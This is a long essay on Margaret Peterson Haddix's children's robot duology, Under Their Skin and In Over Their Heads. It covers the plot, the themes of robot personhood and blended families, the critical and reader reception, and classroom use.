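# Margaret Peterson Haddix's "In Over Their Heads": human and robot siblings in a children's novel

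## The story across the two novels, 2016 to 2017

*In Over Their Heads* is a middle-grade science fiction novel, for readers of roughly 8 to 12, by the American writer Margaret Peterson Haddix. It is about four stepsiblings, two human and two robot, whose parents are all robots, and it finishes the story Haddix began a year earlier in *Under Their Skin*. The robots in these books look and behave enough like people to pass as human. Most of the plot depends on how well they pass, so describing either book properly means revealing its secrets.

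Haddix worked as a newspaper reporter in Indianapolis before she turned to fiction. She had written more than 30 novels by the time the student newspaper East Tennessean interviewed her on her 2016 book tour. Readers knew her best for two long series. Shadow Children is set in a country that outlaws third children, and The Missing is about children whom time travellers stole from history.

Simon & Schuster's children's imprint published *Under Their Skin* on January 5, 2016 and *In Over Their Heads* on April 11, 2017. The publisher's pages for both books list 320 pages and an age range of 8 to 12. The first book's Lexile score, a standard measure of reading difficulty, is 760L. Margaret Peterson Haddix's page for *Under Their Skin* describes it as the first book of a duology, so the two novels tell the whole story.

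### *Under Their Skin*

Nick and Eryn are twelve-year-old fraternal twins in the quiet town of Maywood. Their parents divorced amicably when the twins were little, and the twins live with each parent in turn. In *New siblings’ hidden secrets*, a review for the magazine BookPage, Giarratano (2016) describes the mother as a psychologist and the father as goofy but good-natured. The twins are used to this arrangement when their mother tells them she is remarrying, and the novel opens with Nick's outburst at the news.

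The new husband is Michael. Giarratano describes him as a professor at a local college, while readers on the Goodreads page for *Under Their Skin* call him a computer engineer. He could well be both. The twins will have to move to a new house in the same town, and they will gain a stepsister and a stepbrother, Ava and Jackson. Their mother tries to reassure them by saying they will never meet their stepsiblings.

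Ava and Jackson will have bedrooms in the new house, but the adults have arranged their visits for the days when Nick and Eryn are at their father's, according to the blog PCL Kids Books in its notice of *Under Their Skin* (2016). Eryn in particular cannot see why a mother as logical as theirs would agree to this. The twins see photographs of the two children, which only makes them more curious. Then, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Under Their Skin*, they overhear their mother say that a fact about the stepsiblings would put Nick and Eryn in danger if they ever found it out. The twins later learn that they will endanger the entire family if they keep digging, according to Common Sense Media's summary in *Thought-provoking sci-fi saga has riveting twists*.

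Up to this point the book could be a realistic novel about remarriage, and several readers took it for one. But Haddix leaves clues. Eryn thinks about their daily routine of school, activities, dinner and homework, and notices how closely they all follow rules. She concludes, "It's like we're robots or something." In fact, she and Nick are the only members of their household who are not robots.

The twins get their chance on a snow day in December, when their mother is stuck in traffic and Michael is in a meeting. They break into the locked bedrooms and find them unnervingly similar to their own. In Ava's room they find the address where Ava and Jackson live with their mother, and they walk there through the snow. The stepsiblings are sitting on a flowered couch in a frilly living room. They look ordinary, and at first Nick mostly feels sorry for them because of the furniture.

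According to School Library Journal's review of *Under Their Skin*, Ava and Jackson first appear to be robots, then the twins' mother appears to be one too, and perhaps much of the human race. Common Sense Media places the main revelation at the novel's midpoint. This fits a young Goodreads reader's account that, around page 163, Nick and Eryn watch a video in which a Dr. Speck speaks about the end of humanity and the plan for what should come after it. The twins can then work out that they are human, that they began as frozen embryos, and that robots have raised them.

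Kirkus Reviews describes the children's position as so precarious that they cannot tell even their own parents what they have found out, and every other adult is a robot too. At one point, Eryn responds by announcing that they are going to see the president of the United States. Haddix writes in the summary on her page for the two books that the search for two hidden stepsiblings has turned into a search for a way to save humanity from certain doom.

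The secrecy inside the family does not last to the end of the book. Because robot children are illegal and Ava and Jackson's lives are at risk, the two households leave home together to hide near Mammoth Cave in Kentucky. Nick makes one more discovery there. Kirkus Reviews says only that the last page introduces another secret and leaves readers hanging. Accounts of the sequel make it fairly clear what he has found, because in that book's opening the twins already have a set of papers from a room in the cave.

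### The history behind the story

Haddix reveals the past of this world out of order, and some of it only in the second book. Put back into sequence, it runs roughly like this:

1. Killer robots wipe out the human race. This is the version in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *In Over Their Heads*. The characters do not start out knowing it. A reader on Goodreads' page for *In Over Their Heads* explains that the cause of the extinction had been a mystery to humans and robots alike until the twins found the papers.
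2. Human embryos survive, frozen, in an embryo bank.
3. Robots who pass as people keep society going and set about bringing humanity back.
4. They raise a first generation of human children. Nick and Eryn, at twelve, are among the oldest humans alive. A reader's summary on Litsy's page for *Under Their Skin*, a social network for readers, puts the rule bluntly: everyone over the age of 12 is a robot.
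5. These children are supposed to grow up, re-establish the human race and replace the robots who raised them.
6. Now that there are human children again, the law forbids robot children. Ava and Jackson's parents built a daughter and a son anyway and passed them off as human.

If robots killed everybody, it is odd that robots then took such trouble to undo it. The most natural reading is that different robots were involved, or at least robots with different aims. This fits the Litsy summary, in which some of the robots "might have other ideas" about the return of humans. The law evidently bans building new robot children, not every robot who looks young, since robots who look like teenagers still walk around in this world.

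How long ago the extinction happened is unclear. Kirkus Reviews says centuries, while the Goodreads reader who describes the papers says two generations. The twins' surroundings don't settle the question, because the robots maintain a world that Giarratano recognised as a familiar 21st century, slang and snow days included, and they could have done so for fifty years or three hundred. "Centuries" seems more likely, since Kirkus Reviews also sets the story "far in the future" and a professional reviewer is probably more reliable than one reader's memory. But neither quotes the novel, and Haddix gives no date in the answers to readers' questions on her website.

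### *In Over Their Heads*

The second novel opens with a prologue in which a warning alarm wakes a new character, a girl called Lida Mae, from a deep sleep. Haddix tells only this prologue from Lida Mae's point of view. The chapters that follow switch between the points of view of Nick, Eryn, Ava and Jackson.

The family is in hiding. In *Robot thriller wraps up neatly*, Common Sense Media describes the twins as still getting used to the fact that their parents, step-parents and stepsiblings are all robots. They also carry the secret from the cave. The papers contain a history of the extinction and a set of instructions, which Common Sense Media summarizes as humanity's plan to wipe out every robot, whatever it takes. The people who made the plan are dead, so they presumably left it for their successors. Nick and Eryn would then be the ones meant to carry it out, and the robots within their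 reach are their mother, their father, Michael, Ava and Jackson.

Each side has now tried to destroy the other or intends to. The blog Buxfantasy observes in its review of *In Over Their Heads* (2017) that this makes it hard to say who the antagonists are. The children also disagree about this. Eryn is frightened and moves toward extreme views, while Nick is more forgiving.

Haddix had a practical reason for setting the story in Mammoth Cave, a real place and the longest known cave system in the world. On the question page for *In Over Their Heads*, she first says that the cave is cool, then explains that anywhere with a connection to the outside, every other robot would have learned at once what the family was doing. The robots share a network, so a robot parent who is connected to it, as one would be in Maywood, cannot keep a secret from the rest. The network is also a good reason for the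 twins' silence in the first book, when telling their mother anything might have meant telling everyone.

Her second reason is that Lida Mae's family and what Haddix calls "the original efforts to save humanity" had to be somewhere nobody would have found them. She concedes that another big cave system or remote spot would have worked, but she had visited Mammoth Cave more than any other and was fascinated by the uses people had found for it. Doctors once thought it was a healthy place for tuberculosis patients to live, for example. In the acknowledgments to *Under Their Skin*, she also says that a nearby sinkhole that swallowed eight Corvettes gave her the idea for where to set an important scene.

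Cindy Mitchell, a library teacher who reviews for the site Kiss the Book, gives the clearest order of events in her Goodreads review. Jackson soon "goes haywire" and needs new parts, so he and his father have to leave the cave where everybody is hiding and go into town. Jackson is illegal, so the police are a danger to him, and Kirkus Reviews reports that he gives himself superpowers to escape them. His father is legal but built to be on the network, and in town he gets reconnected to it and learns what Mitchell calls terrible news.

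Mitchell does not repeat the news. By Haddix's account of how the network works, sending information out over the connection should be as dangerous as receiving it, because the father knows where the family is hiding. The episode also seems to make the two of them turn back. Another Goodreads reader was fond of Jackson for taking care of his father and for his attempts to learn to drive, which presumably happen on the same journey.

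Lida Mae, meanwhile, has found the others. Mitchell places this meeting after Jackson and his father leave, while Kirkus Reviews places it before. She offers the group shelter from a coming blizzard. She has old-fashioned ways and a thick backwoods dialect, with words like "you'uns." She says that she descends from a Pilgrim and a Shawnee chief, that her family has lived in and around the caves for generations, and that she wants to help. She gives the group some information and then disappears.

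Lida Mae's story conflicts with the novels' history. Humans died out, and every human now alive is a child of about twelve or younger whom robots raised from an embryo. Unless that history is wrong, no human family can have lived quietly in Kentucky for generations. A warning alarm also seems out of place in the life of an isolated settler. Kirkus Reviews partly confirms the suspicion, reporting that the group learns Lida Mae "is not what she claims to be."

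The review stops there, and the other clues are indirect. Haddix says that Lida Mae's family and the original efforts to save humanity had to stay hidden in the same place, which suggests a connection between them. A Goodreads reader complains that the sequel uses the same plot twist as the first book. The first book's big twist was that people who seemed human were robots, so the complaint would make sense if Lida Mae were a robot too, but the reader doesn't link it to her. It is reasonable to infer, but not certain, that she is a robot.

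About two thirds of the way through, by Mitchell's estimate, Nick uncovers a second giant secret in the caves, and the book goes from slow to very fast. Kirkus Reviews says Jackson's new powers come in handy when the group meets something unexpected in the cave. One reader found what she calls the "skeleton family" creepy and disturbing, and thought it raised an ethical question worth asking. The catalogue summary at Round Rock Public Library, under *Under their skin*, has the four children trying to save humanity from killer robots, so the robots of the extinction, or others like them, are still a danger in the second book.

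The ending is abrupt. One Goodreads reader says the story breaks off at the climax and skips to an epilogue that explains in a few pages how everybody lived happily ever after. Mitchell finished the book confused about where the story had ended up, but readers' descriptions agree on the general outcome. The plan to destroy the robots fails. Humans and robots learn to trust each other and live together, with this family leading the way, and by then the four children see one another as brothers and sisters.

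How the peace comes about is less clear. The best hint comes from the reader who disliked the "skeleton family". She also objected to the book's idea that giving people knowledge is enough to change their minds, because she thinks people also have to decide to change. If she is right about the book, the conflict ends at least partly because the truth gets out. That would be a reversal for the family, who have spent two books hiding from a network that would have spread the truth at once. Asked whether there would be a third book, Haddix answered "Probably not" and said she wanted readers to imagine what might happen next.

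## What the novel says about robot personhood, identity and living together

In the cave, Nick and Eryn find a plan to wipe out all robots, including their mother. By then nobody in the family doubts that she is a robot. The twins have to decide whether that makes it acceptable to destroy her, so they have to distinguish being human from being a person. Being human is a matter of biology in these books, and the twins are human while Ava, Jackson and the parents are not. A person is someone whose interests and rights others have to take into account. The law against robot children and the plan to wipe out robots both assume that anyone who isn't human doesn't count as a person.

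Real children mix the two questions as well. In *We Are the Robots*, Austin Kleon (2017) describes a robot-obsessed boy, Owen, who seems to be working out what he is by asking what robots lack. He asks whether robots poop and whether they get scared. Only the question about fear has much moral weight, because a robot with no digestion might still suffer, and people could be cruel to a robot that can be scared.

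The frozen embryos in Haddix's plot also raise the question of who counts as a person. They are biologically human, but people disagree deeply about whether an embryo is a person. Kate Willis, a novelist who reviewed both books on Goodreads, was pleased to find what she called pro-life questions in *Under Their Skin*, though she wanted Haddix to make them more powerful. Readers who base personhood on being human will include the embryos but not Ava, while those who base it on having thoughts and feelings will include Ava, if she has them, but not the embryos.

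Another reader on the same page reports that the first novel does distinguish humans from other intelligent creatures, because humans philosophise and have religion. This reader welcomed the idea and linked it to the belief that God made humans in his image. This is only one reader's account, and another reader's quotation may conflict with it. That reader quotes an interpretation of the Bluebeard folk tale as a story about the abuse of patriarchal power, and connects it with the twins' mother. If the interpretation is hers, a robot is already doing something close to philosophy. The ability to philosophise might help to define humanity, but it can't settle who has a right to live, since newborn babies lack it and nobody concludes that they have no rights.

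### Chapters for Ava and Jackson

Haddix tells the first book through the twins, so readers see the robots from outside. Ava and Jackson first puzzle the twins and then shock them. The twins "cannot fathom their discovery," according to School Library Journal's review of *Under Their Skin*. The young reviewer in Teen Ink's *Under Their Skin by Margaret Haddix* thinks the discovery horrifies them, and draws the lesson that ignorance is bliss. One adult on Goodreads' page for *Under Their Skin* grew fond of the twins but "honestly couldn't care what happened" to anybody else.

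That is a problem for a sequel about whether those other characters should live. In the second book, Haddix gives Ava and Jackson chapters of their own. She explains on her question page for *In Over Their Heads* that she knew the robot children would see things very differently from the twins and thought all four viewpoints were important. Nick, Eryn and Jackson have the same number of chapters, and Ava has one more. Haddix did not keep to a fixed order of viewpoints, because she didn't want to restrict the story. Jackson's chapters were the hardest to balance, since he is so far away from the others.

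Haddix had done something similar in her Shadow Children books, where minor characters from one novel became the main characters of another. In Barnes & Noble's *An Interview with Margaret Peterson Haddix*, she recalls that it was as if one of them, Nina, had told her, "Hey, I've got a story, too." In Publishers Weekly's *Children's Bookshelf Talks with Margaret Peterson Haddix*, she also says how much she enjoyed this. So the new viewpoints may come as much from her habits as a novelist as from any opinion about robots. She told Barnes & Noble that her first aim is a good story, and that few things put children off faster than a preachy book.

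Many readers did warm to the robots. On the Goodreads page for *In Over Their Heads*, one reviewer loved Ava's chapters because Haddix makes her "robotism visible but not overpowering." She added that hearing from robots makes you realize how similar they sometimes are to humans. Another liked all four children equally, which was rare for her. Willis liked the book mainly because of Jackson. These reviews can't reliably show whether opinions changed between the two books, because mostly different people reviewed each one and those who disliked the robots had less reason to continue. One reader of the first novel, who can't stand robots in general, planned to get the sequel only to give her "poor brain a completion."

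*In Over Their Heads* is narrated in the third person, according to Kirkus Reviews, and this affects what the view inside a robot's mind can prove about robots. If a robot says "I'm frightened," a sceptic can answer that somebody built it to produce that sentence. But when a novel's narrator reports that a robot is frightened, it is frightened within the novel. By writing that sentence, the author assumes that the robot has an inner life, which is exactly what the sceptic doubted.

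The technique also works on almost any kind of character. Redeemed Reader's *A Rover's Story by Jasmine Warga* (2022) reviews a children's novel that alternates between the voices of Res, a Mars rover, and a girl called Sophie. The reviewer finds Res so appealing that "a reader can easily forget he's a robot," even though Res could never pass as human. If a good writer can make readers attribute a mind to a Mars rover, then their attributing one to Ava is weak evidence about whether robots have minds.

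Ava's chapters let a child consider a moral question without first having to settle whether robots can have minds. If a robot can think and feel, is it all right to destroy her for being a robot? Most readers will probably think not, and they will have learned that any objection they had to robots rested on the belief that robots have no minds, not on what robots are made of.

A hardened sceptic would not accept the supposition, for reasons like those in *Mama Bots*, the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's review of the novel *The Mother Code*. The reviewer argues that nobody can separate beliefs from memories, that beliefs are in the body, and that personality comes from experience. The robots in that novel have soft hands, nutrient dispensers and cocoons to hold children, but the reviewer considers all this "nowhere near a mother's face, body, or presence."

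Some of that criticism doesn't apply to Haddix's robots. The twins' mother has a face and body convincing enough to fool her own children for twelve years, and she has the experience of raising them. The reviewer's argument about hormones is harder to answer. If feelings depend on living tissue, then Ava has no feelings, even though some chapters are told from her point of view.

### A family without a common origin

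Haddix makes it hard to tell the two human children from the two robots by how they live. Robots raised the human twins, whose daily routine reminds Eryn of robots, while Ava and Jackson are robots whose parents bring them up as human children. Some readers found the humans more mechanical than the robots. On Goodreads' page for *Under Their Skin*, Willis calls the twins "slightly emotionless preteens," and another reader had so much trouble telling them apart that they might as well have been clones. This may just be thin characterization, but children who had only known robot parents might well turn out a little flat. A third reader, who found some of the twins' behaviour unrealistic, said it might make more sense after the big reveal.

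Ancestry doesn't hold the family together either. The twins, Nick and Eryn, began as frozen embryos, so they have no genetic tie to the mother who raised them. They are the only blood relatives in the two households, assuming both embryos came from the same parents. Everyone else is related because somebody decided to marry, build a child or raise one.

A stepfamily is a good setting for this because many young readers already know that they can gain a brother at twelve. For the sequel, Common Sense Media suggests that parents and children discuss how the science fiction helps Haddix address blended families. For the first book, it suggests discussing the compromises stepfamilies have to make and household rules that seem arbitrary until you know the reason. One example is the rule that the twins must never meet their stepsiblings, which seems absurd or unkind until they learn how much danger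 the secret puts everyone in.

By the second book, the four children are siblings in practice as well as in law. Willis liked how they "embraced siblinghood" and found the friendship between Nick and Ava especially sweet. They could have refused to accept each other as siblings, and the twins had an unusually good reason to refuse, given the papers in the cave.

Family feeling is an incomplete argument for robot rights, though. In the summary on Haddix's page for *Under Their Skin*, the twins look for a way to save the world "without sacrificing their newly discovered family." That is a reason to spare Ava, Jackson and the parents, but not a robot the twins have never met. The same summary soon widens the aim to saving "everyone—human and robotic," and for that the twins need a reason that doesn't depend on Ava being their sister. Living with her might help them find one, if they come to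 see that a stranger could have the same qualities they value in her.

### Illegal children

Haddix had written about forbidden children long before she invented Ava and Jackson. On her question page for *Among the Hidden*, the first of the Shadow Children novels, she says the idea came when she and her husband were deciding whether to have a third child. She thought in frustration that if overpopulation were really so serious, there would be a law against it, and then wondered what would happen if there were. In the world she created, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Haddix, Margaret Peterson*, a totalitarian government sets up the Population Police to enforce a two-child limit, and unregistered children face stigma and then death.

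Giarratano compared the first robot novel to this series because both raise questions about the sanctity of life and what makes something human. One Goodreads reader started *Under Their Skin* thinking it ran parallel to the older books.

A third child and a robot child are in much the same moral position. They have done nothing wrong, but they face punishment because their parents broke the law by having them. Both also hide what they are to survive. Luke, the hero of *Among the Hidden*, uses a fake ID, and Ava and Jackson pass as human. Haddix told Barnes & Noble that her research for the series included the difficulties of Jewish children coming out of hiding after the Second World War. She continued the series because she pictured Luke in bed among strangers, whispering his real name so as not to lose it.

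The two laws are based on opposite justifications. Luke's government says there are too many people. In the robot novels there are hardly any, and robot children would take up places in a generation that is supposed to be human. In both cases, the authorities have decided that certain children should not exist, for the good of humanity. The robot law is stranger because the only adults available to enforce it are robots.

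A defender of that law could argue that Ava is a product, and that banning her is no worse than banning a dangerous toy. The Population Police couldn't make that argument about Luke, who is obviously a child. Comparing Ava with Luke doesn't refute the defender, because the comparison shows that the law is cruel only if Ava is a person. But Luke's story is also relevant to the robot novels because it shows that being human isn't enough to keep a child safe, since his government knew he was human and hunted him anyway.

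### The pacemaker and the memory chip

On her question page for *In Over Their Heads*, Haddix answers a question about whether robots and humans could ever be seen as equals. She says she is no expert on robotics or its ethics but finds the subject fascinating, and she thinks today's children may be the ones who decide about robot rights and human rights. Her research for the two novels led her to think that the categories of robot and human might blur at some point.

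Haddix starts with an existing device, the pacemaker, which sits in a patient's chest and prompts the heart to beat. Nobody thinks it makes the patient less human. She then imagines that doctors could treat Alzheimer's disease with a computer chip in the brain. Would people "who can only access their memories electronically" be more robot or more human? She expects most people to feel that this differs from the pacemaker, then asks, "But is it? Why?"

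She leaves the question to readers. A machine can support a person's mind, as well as the heart, without taking away their humanity. The most obvious objection is that a heart is just a pump, so you are the same person when a machine helps it, whereas your memories are a large part of who you are. But the memories in her example still belong to the patient, who acquired them by living, and the chip only gives access to them. If a grandmother recognizes her grandchildren again thanks to a chip, it would be odd to say that she has become less human.

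The example also helps separate being human from being a person, although Haddix doesn't put it that way. Even if somebody insisted that the grandmother was now "more robot," her family still couldn't switch her off. She could still be happy or afraid, and she would have the same rights as before.

The grandmother was a person before she had a chip, so her example tests how much machinery a person can take on and still be a person, whereas Ava was machinery from the beginning. One could try to extend the argument to Ava by imagining the grandmother's brain replaced a little at a time until nothing biological was left, and then asking at which step she stopped being a person. Haddix doesn't take the argument that far, and a sceptic could resist it. Just as evening turns into night at no exact minute, the grandmother's experiences might fade out gradually even if no single replacement ended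 them.

So we can't learn from the example whether a being built from scratch has experiences, or what rights it would have if it did. Behaviour is hard to use as evidence, at least for robots like Haddix's. They behave like people, but they have to pass as people, and they might manage that with or without feelings.

Haddix isn't sure that humans would behave well even if they had the answers. She would like to believe that people will settle such questions with calm, reason and compassion, but she notes that humans "don't even have a great record of treating one another as equals" and thinks working out what is fair might be turbulent. People who persecuted others usually had evidence that their victims could suffer, and it did little to stop them. Better evidence about robot minds might have just as little effect.

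### Living together

Robots exterminated humans in this world's past, and humans plan to exterminate robots in return, so its history gives little reason to think the two can coexist. The characters discuss this at length, and one Goodreads reader grew tired of the "robots are bad-robots are good" rhetoric.

But the violence is a better argument against revenge than against living together. The twins are twelve and did not help write the plan. Their mother is a psychologist who raised two human children, and no reader or reviewer accuses her of killing anyone. Condemning the twins or their mother for what others of their kind did or intended would punish them for belonging to a group. Common Sense Media suggests that families discuss whether violence is an effective way to achieve a goal in the novel. Judging by the extermination, it isn't, since robots themselves later brought humanity back.

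Secrets do almost as much damage. The parents hid what they were, and the twins later hide what they have read. Both have sensible reasons, but each secret gives the other side more cause for suspicion. Another reader observes that the children constantly have to reconsider whom they can trust, even within their family.

Willis liked the theme of "both cultures wanting the same thing, and the tensions that raised." She doesn't name the thing, but survival and children seem most likely. Ava and Jackson's parents broke the law to have a daughter and a son, while other robots devoted twelve years to Nick and Eryn. A shared aim brings peace only if both sides can have what they want, and the law is based on the assumption that they can't. Robot and human children are rivals if every robot child takes the place of a human one, but the law loses its main justification if there is room for both,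 and four children in one family are a small piece of evidence that there is.

Humans and robots are also better off together. One Goodreads reader describes them overcoming their differences and using their abilities for a common goal. Jackson's powers are useful in the cave, and the same reader thought that Nick's strengths finally came out in this book. These abilities give each side a practical reason to want the other around, but that reason would protect robots only while they were useful. Jackson and his father care for each other regardless of usefulness. When Jackson breaks down, his father takes him into town for parts despite the danger, and Jackson later looks after his father.

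Willis objects, though, that the novel relies too much on the truth to change minds, when people also "have to decide to change." Truth plays a similar role in Haddix's earlier Shadow Children series, which SF Encyclopedia says ends hopefully, with the public finally recognizing who the true villains are.

Willis has a point. Information can correct a mistake, so someone who fears robots because they think all robots are killers might change their mind after hearing about the twins' mother. It won't do much to persuade someone who wants the robots gone whether or not they are dangerous. Haddix seems aware of this. She told Barnes & Noble that it amazed her how ordinary and supposedly good people had accepted dictators like Hitler. In her answers on *In Over Their Heads*, she says it was fun to imagine "how completely differently they all interpreted some of the same information." The twins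 have the same papers and still come to disagree about the robots.

Within the family, then, Haddix has a fairly good reply. The twins know the facts early on, but knowing them doesn't reconcile anybody. The children come to trust one another by facing danger together and by choosing to. One Goodreads reader took the lesson to be that people can achieve a better future "if we can choose to work together," which is close to what Willis wanted.

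It is much harder to see how the reply would work for everyone else. The robots' network could spread the truth in an instant, but robots who learn it would still have to decide what to do, and they haven't spent weeks in a cave with Nick and Ava. Haddix held herself to a stricter standard of realism in *Among the Hidden*. She explains on that book's question page that she liked Luke's friend Jen more and more and looked for every possible way to save her, but let her die because no rescue seemed realistic in such a controlling society. Ava and Jackson are luckier, because the society that outlawed them changes its mind within a short epilogue, and readers have to imagine most of the persuading.

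## Reception, classroom use and what followed, 2016 to 2026

The hurried epilogue lost Haddix some goodwill. Most reviewers and readers preferred *Under Their Skin*, in which she could raise many questions and leave the answers to the sequel.

### Reviews of the first book

Booklist, the American Library Association's review magazine, gave *Under Their Skin* a starred review, which marks outstanding books. Simon & Schuster's page for the book quotes Booklist's opinion that the story is "on a bull's-eye for its middle-grade audience." It also quotes Publishers Weekly, which found the worldbuilding solid and the premise intriguing. Publishers choose the most favorable sentences to quote, but School Library Journal's full review is just as favorable. It recommends the book for grades 4 to 7 and predicts that it will interest "even the most reluctant reader."

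Kirkus Reviews was more measured, calling *Under Their Skin* "A solid middle-grade read." It also praised Nick and Eryn for seeming less annoyingly impulsive than the heroes of Haddix's Missing series. Common Sense Media found the opening chapters talky but thought that readers who pushed past them would be glad they had. The second book drew stronger complaints about talkiness.

The first book, *Under Their Skin*, also did well with the people who choose books for schools and libraries. It was selected for Choose to Read Ohio, a State Library of Ohio programme that promotes Ohio writers. Haddix had an advantage there because she grew up on an Ohio farm and lives in Columbus. The novel was also a 2018–2019 nominee in Wyoming, where she had no such advantage, for the Indian Paintbrush Book Award, which schoolchildren vote on. The Junior Library Guild, a subscription service for libraries,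 picked the novel for its mystery and adventure list in 2016. The Guild's page for the book lists the Wyoming nomination and the Triple Crown National Book Award for 2016–2017.

The sequel has a much shorter record. TeachingBooks' *State Lists for In Over Their Heads* has only one entry, the 2017–2018 middle-school list of South Dakota's Young Adult Reading Program. Sequels rarely do as well as first books on such lists, because few schools will ask children to start a story halfway through. The shorter record is therefore only weak evidence that librarians thought the sequel was worse.

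### Reviews of the sequel

Kirkus Reviews (2017) summed up *In Over Their Heads* as "Patented Haddix adventure." Haddix's page for the book reprints the phrase as praise, and it is praise for a child who wants another Haddix novel. But the reviewer also wrote that the plot, a beleaguered family against the world, is familiar from Haddix's other series. The reviewer thought Lida Mae's Kentucky dialect "veers toward the extreme," but said she adds some local colour.

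Haddix's page also quotes Booklist: "There's no stopping until the heart-pounding conclusion." The page uses Booklist's starred review of the first book to advertise the sequel but mentions no star for the sequel itself, which probably didn't receive one.

Other reviewers had reservations, mainly about the pace. Common Sense Media called the narrative "awfully talky" and warned that some readers might grow impatient before the suspenseful climax, though it still thought the book a fun ride. The blog Buxfantasy found the first half too slow to get to the point and the second half gripping. Cindy Mitchell, the library teacher, found the late action breathtaking but still rated the novel only "optional" for elementary and middle schools. Booklist's description seems to fit the last third of the book best.

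In the first book, the characters are trying to find out what everyone is, and each discovery moves the plot. In the second, they already know and have to decide what they owe one another, which they can hardly do without talking. Their long discussions are probably much of what reviewers found slow, but they also make the novel interesting on robot personhood.

Reviewers also disagreed about the four viewpoints. Common Sense Media's reviewer sometimes found it hard to remember "who is taking center stage and why." The Buxfantasy reviewer doesn't usually like stories with several narrators, but thought this one worked because the characters felt so differently about the situation.

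The harshest professional rating of *In Over Their Heads* may have been misreported. The bookseller Past Forward's listing cites the July 2017 issue of the Horn Book Guide and gives its rating as "Below Average, With Minor Flaw." The Guide reviewed nearly every new American children's hardcover, usually in sixty words or fewer, and rated each from 1 to 6, according to The Horn Book's *Horn Book Guide history*. But "below average" doesn't appear on the scale that Sanders (2011) copied out for other picture-book writers in *It's A Sign!*. On that scale, 1 is the best grade, 4 means "Recommended, with minor flaws," and 5 means marginal and seriously flawed.

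The bookseller's phrase "minor flaw" fits only a grade of 4. If the Guide still used the same wording in 2017, it was recommending the book. A 4 was also an ordinary grade. Of the 329 picture books in the issue Sanders read, the vast majority got a 3 or a 4, and none got a 1.

### What readers thought

By January 2026, 747 people had rated *In Over Their Heads* on Goodreads, with an average rating of about 3.84 out of 5. The most common rating was four stars, given by about a third of them, while 30 percent gave it five stars and 9 percent gave it one or two.

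Many of the reviewers are plainly adults, including teachers and long-standing fans, so they are not a sample of children. One would have given the book three stars for herself but gave it four on behalf of its intended audience, so some ratings are adults' guesses about what children would like. Most of the reviewers had also liked the first book enough to read this one, which should push the average rating up, although it also raised their expectations.

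Their most common complaint is the slow pace. One reader found "way too much downtime and conversation" in the first two thirds, and another blamed the length of the text. But TeachingBooks lists *In Over Their Heads* at 55,209 words and *Under Their Skin* at 55,870, so length can't explain why the second book would be slower than the first. The trouble is that the action starts late. Mitchell estimated that it takes off after two thirds of the book, which leaves about 18,000 words for Nick's discovery in the caves, the climax and the peace. She thought the ending needed another 25 to 50 pages.

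The novelist Kate Willis disliked the repeated plot twist, and another reader wished the book had as many twists as the first. Readers who were fooled by the first book will probably be suspicious of Lida Mae from the start.

The ending drew the angriest remarks. One reader called it "a deus ex machina if there ever was one," meaning a rescue that comes from nowhere, and others found it rushed or too tidy. But Common Sense Media wrote in its headline that the thriller "wraps up neatly," apparently as a compliment, and one Goodreads reader loved seeing the loose ends tied up. The complaint about the ending is more serious than the one about pace, because both novels build up to the question of how humans and robots could make peace, and the ending fails for a reader who doesn't believe the answer.

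A less common complaint is about the parents. One reader, who liked the novel very much, said the adults were invisible and useless except on one occasion. Children's writers often push parents aside so that the children can act, but their absence is a bigger loss here than usual because these parents would have had a lot to say about robot personhood.

Readers praised the characters most. They liked the growing bond between the four siblings, and several singled out Ava's chapters or Jackson. Some also defended the plot. One thought the sequel slightly better than the first book because it had more action, and another ignored everything else until she had finished it. Becky Laney, reviewing the book on her blog Becky's Book Reviews, liked the two novels as a single story and compared them to one good episode of *The Twilight Zone*, the eerie television series. The comparison is apt because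 those episodes often depend on one big reveal, and it may also explain why the second half of the story was harder to write.

### The books in classrooms and at home

Recommendations differ on which grades the books suit. The publisher suggests grades 3 to 7 for *Under Their Skin*, the Junior Library Guild grades 2 to 6, and TeachingBooks grades 5 to 8. TeachingBooks puts the reading level of both novels at about fifth grade, when American children are ten or eleven. One Goodreads reviewer was thinking of reading the first book aloud to her fifth graders and letting them read the second on their own. Giarratano recommended the first for middle-school book clubs.

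Teachers can find ready-made material for both books. For the first, TeachingBooks lists a curriculum guide from an organisation called Best Beginnings and a toolkit from the State Library of Ohio, presumably made for the Choose to Read Ohio selection. For the second, it lists a guide under Haddix's name, and her website links to a discussion guide. TeacherVision, a lesson-materials site, also offers a curriculum guide to the sequel that follows the Common Core, learning standards shared by many American states. Its activities connect the plot with character development and with social and emotional learning, and its many discussion questions are meant to develop close reading. TeacherVision calls the book a fantasy novel, although stories about robots are usually classed as science fiction.

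In a lesson plan posted on a blog, *Under Their Skin by Margaret Peterson Haddix* (2017), students fill in a three-column chart. In the middle column they list at least five moments when the twins learn something important, and in the outer columns they record how Eryn and Nick each respond, with evidence from the text. Then they decide which twin responded better.

The exercise would suit the sequel even better, with a column each for Ava and Jackson. All four children have to respond to a plan to destroy robots, but only Ava and Jackson are robots. A student who thinks Eryn's fear is reasonable would have to write it next to Ava's reaction to the same news.

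Besides questions on stepfamilies and violence, Common Sense Media suggests that families ask, "Do you think robots will ever entirely take the place of humans?" and which jobs robots can do better. These two fit the novel badly, though they are good questions about robots in general, because robots have already taken the place of humans in Haddix's world. The list leaves out the question that the plot makes urgent, whether it would be wrong to destroy Ava.

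### *The School for Whatnots*

Haddix has not gone back to the four siblings. Her website lists only two books in the series, and she answered "Probably not" when readers asked about another on her question page for *In Over Their Heads*. One Goodreads reader had expected several more novels and was sorry, while another was glad that the story didn't drag on. Asked about a sequel to a later novel, *The School for Whatnots*, Haddix said she had no plans for one but had learned to "never say never," because she had sometimes written sequels to books she thought were finished, in some cases many years later.

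*The School for Whatnots*, published in March 2022, brought Haddix back to robots that pass as human. Max's billionaire parents fear that human friends would only want his money, so they buy him whatnots, androids that look and act like children, as playmates. Unlike the school's other pupils, his best friend, Josie, is a human posing as a whatnot. According to Publishers Weekly's review (2022), her mother died just after giving birth, in an overwhelmed charity hospital, and her father later accepted a stranger's offer of a better education for her than he could afford. In return, Josie has to live alone at the school, "pretending to be a robot pretending to be a child."

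Ava and Jackson are robots among humans, or at least among people who pass for human, and Ava has to pass as human to stay alive. Josie, a human girl among robots, has to pass as one of them to get a good education. She leaves Max a note that reads "No matter what anyone tells you, I'm real" at the end of fifth grade, when he is due to move on to human friends.

The note can't prove much, because a well-made whatnot could write the same words. Josie claims only to be human, which a doctor could check in five minutes, but no medical test would show whether Ava is a person.

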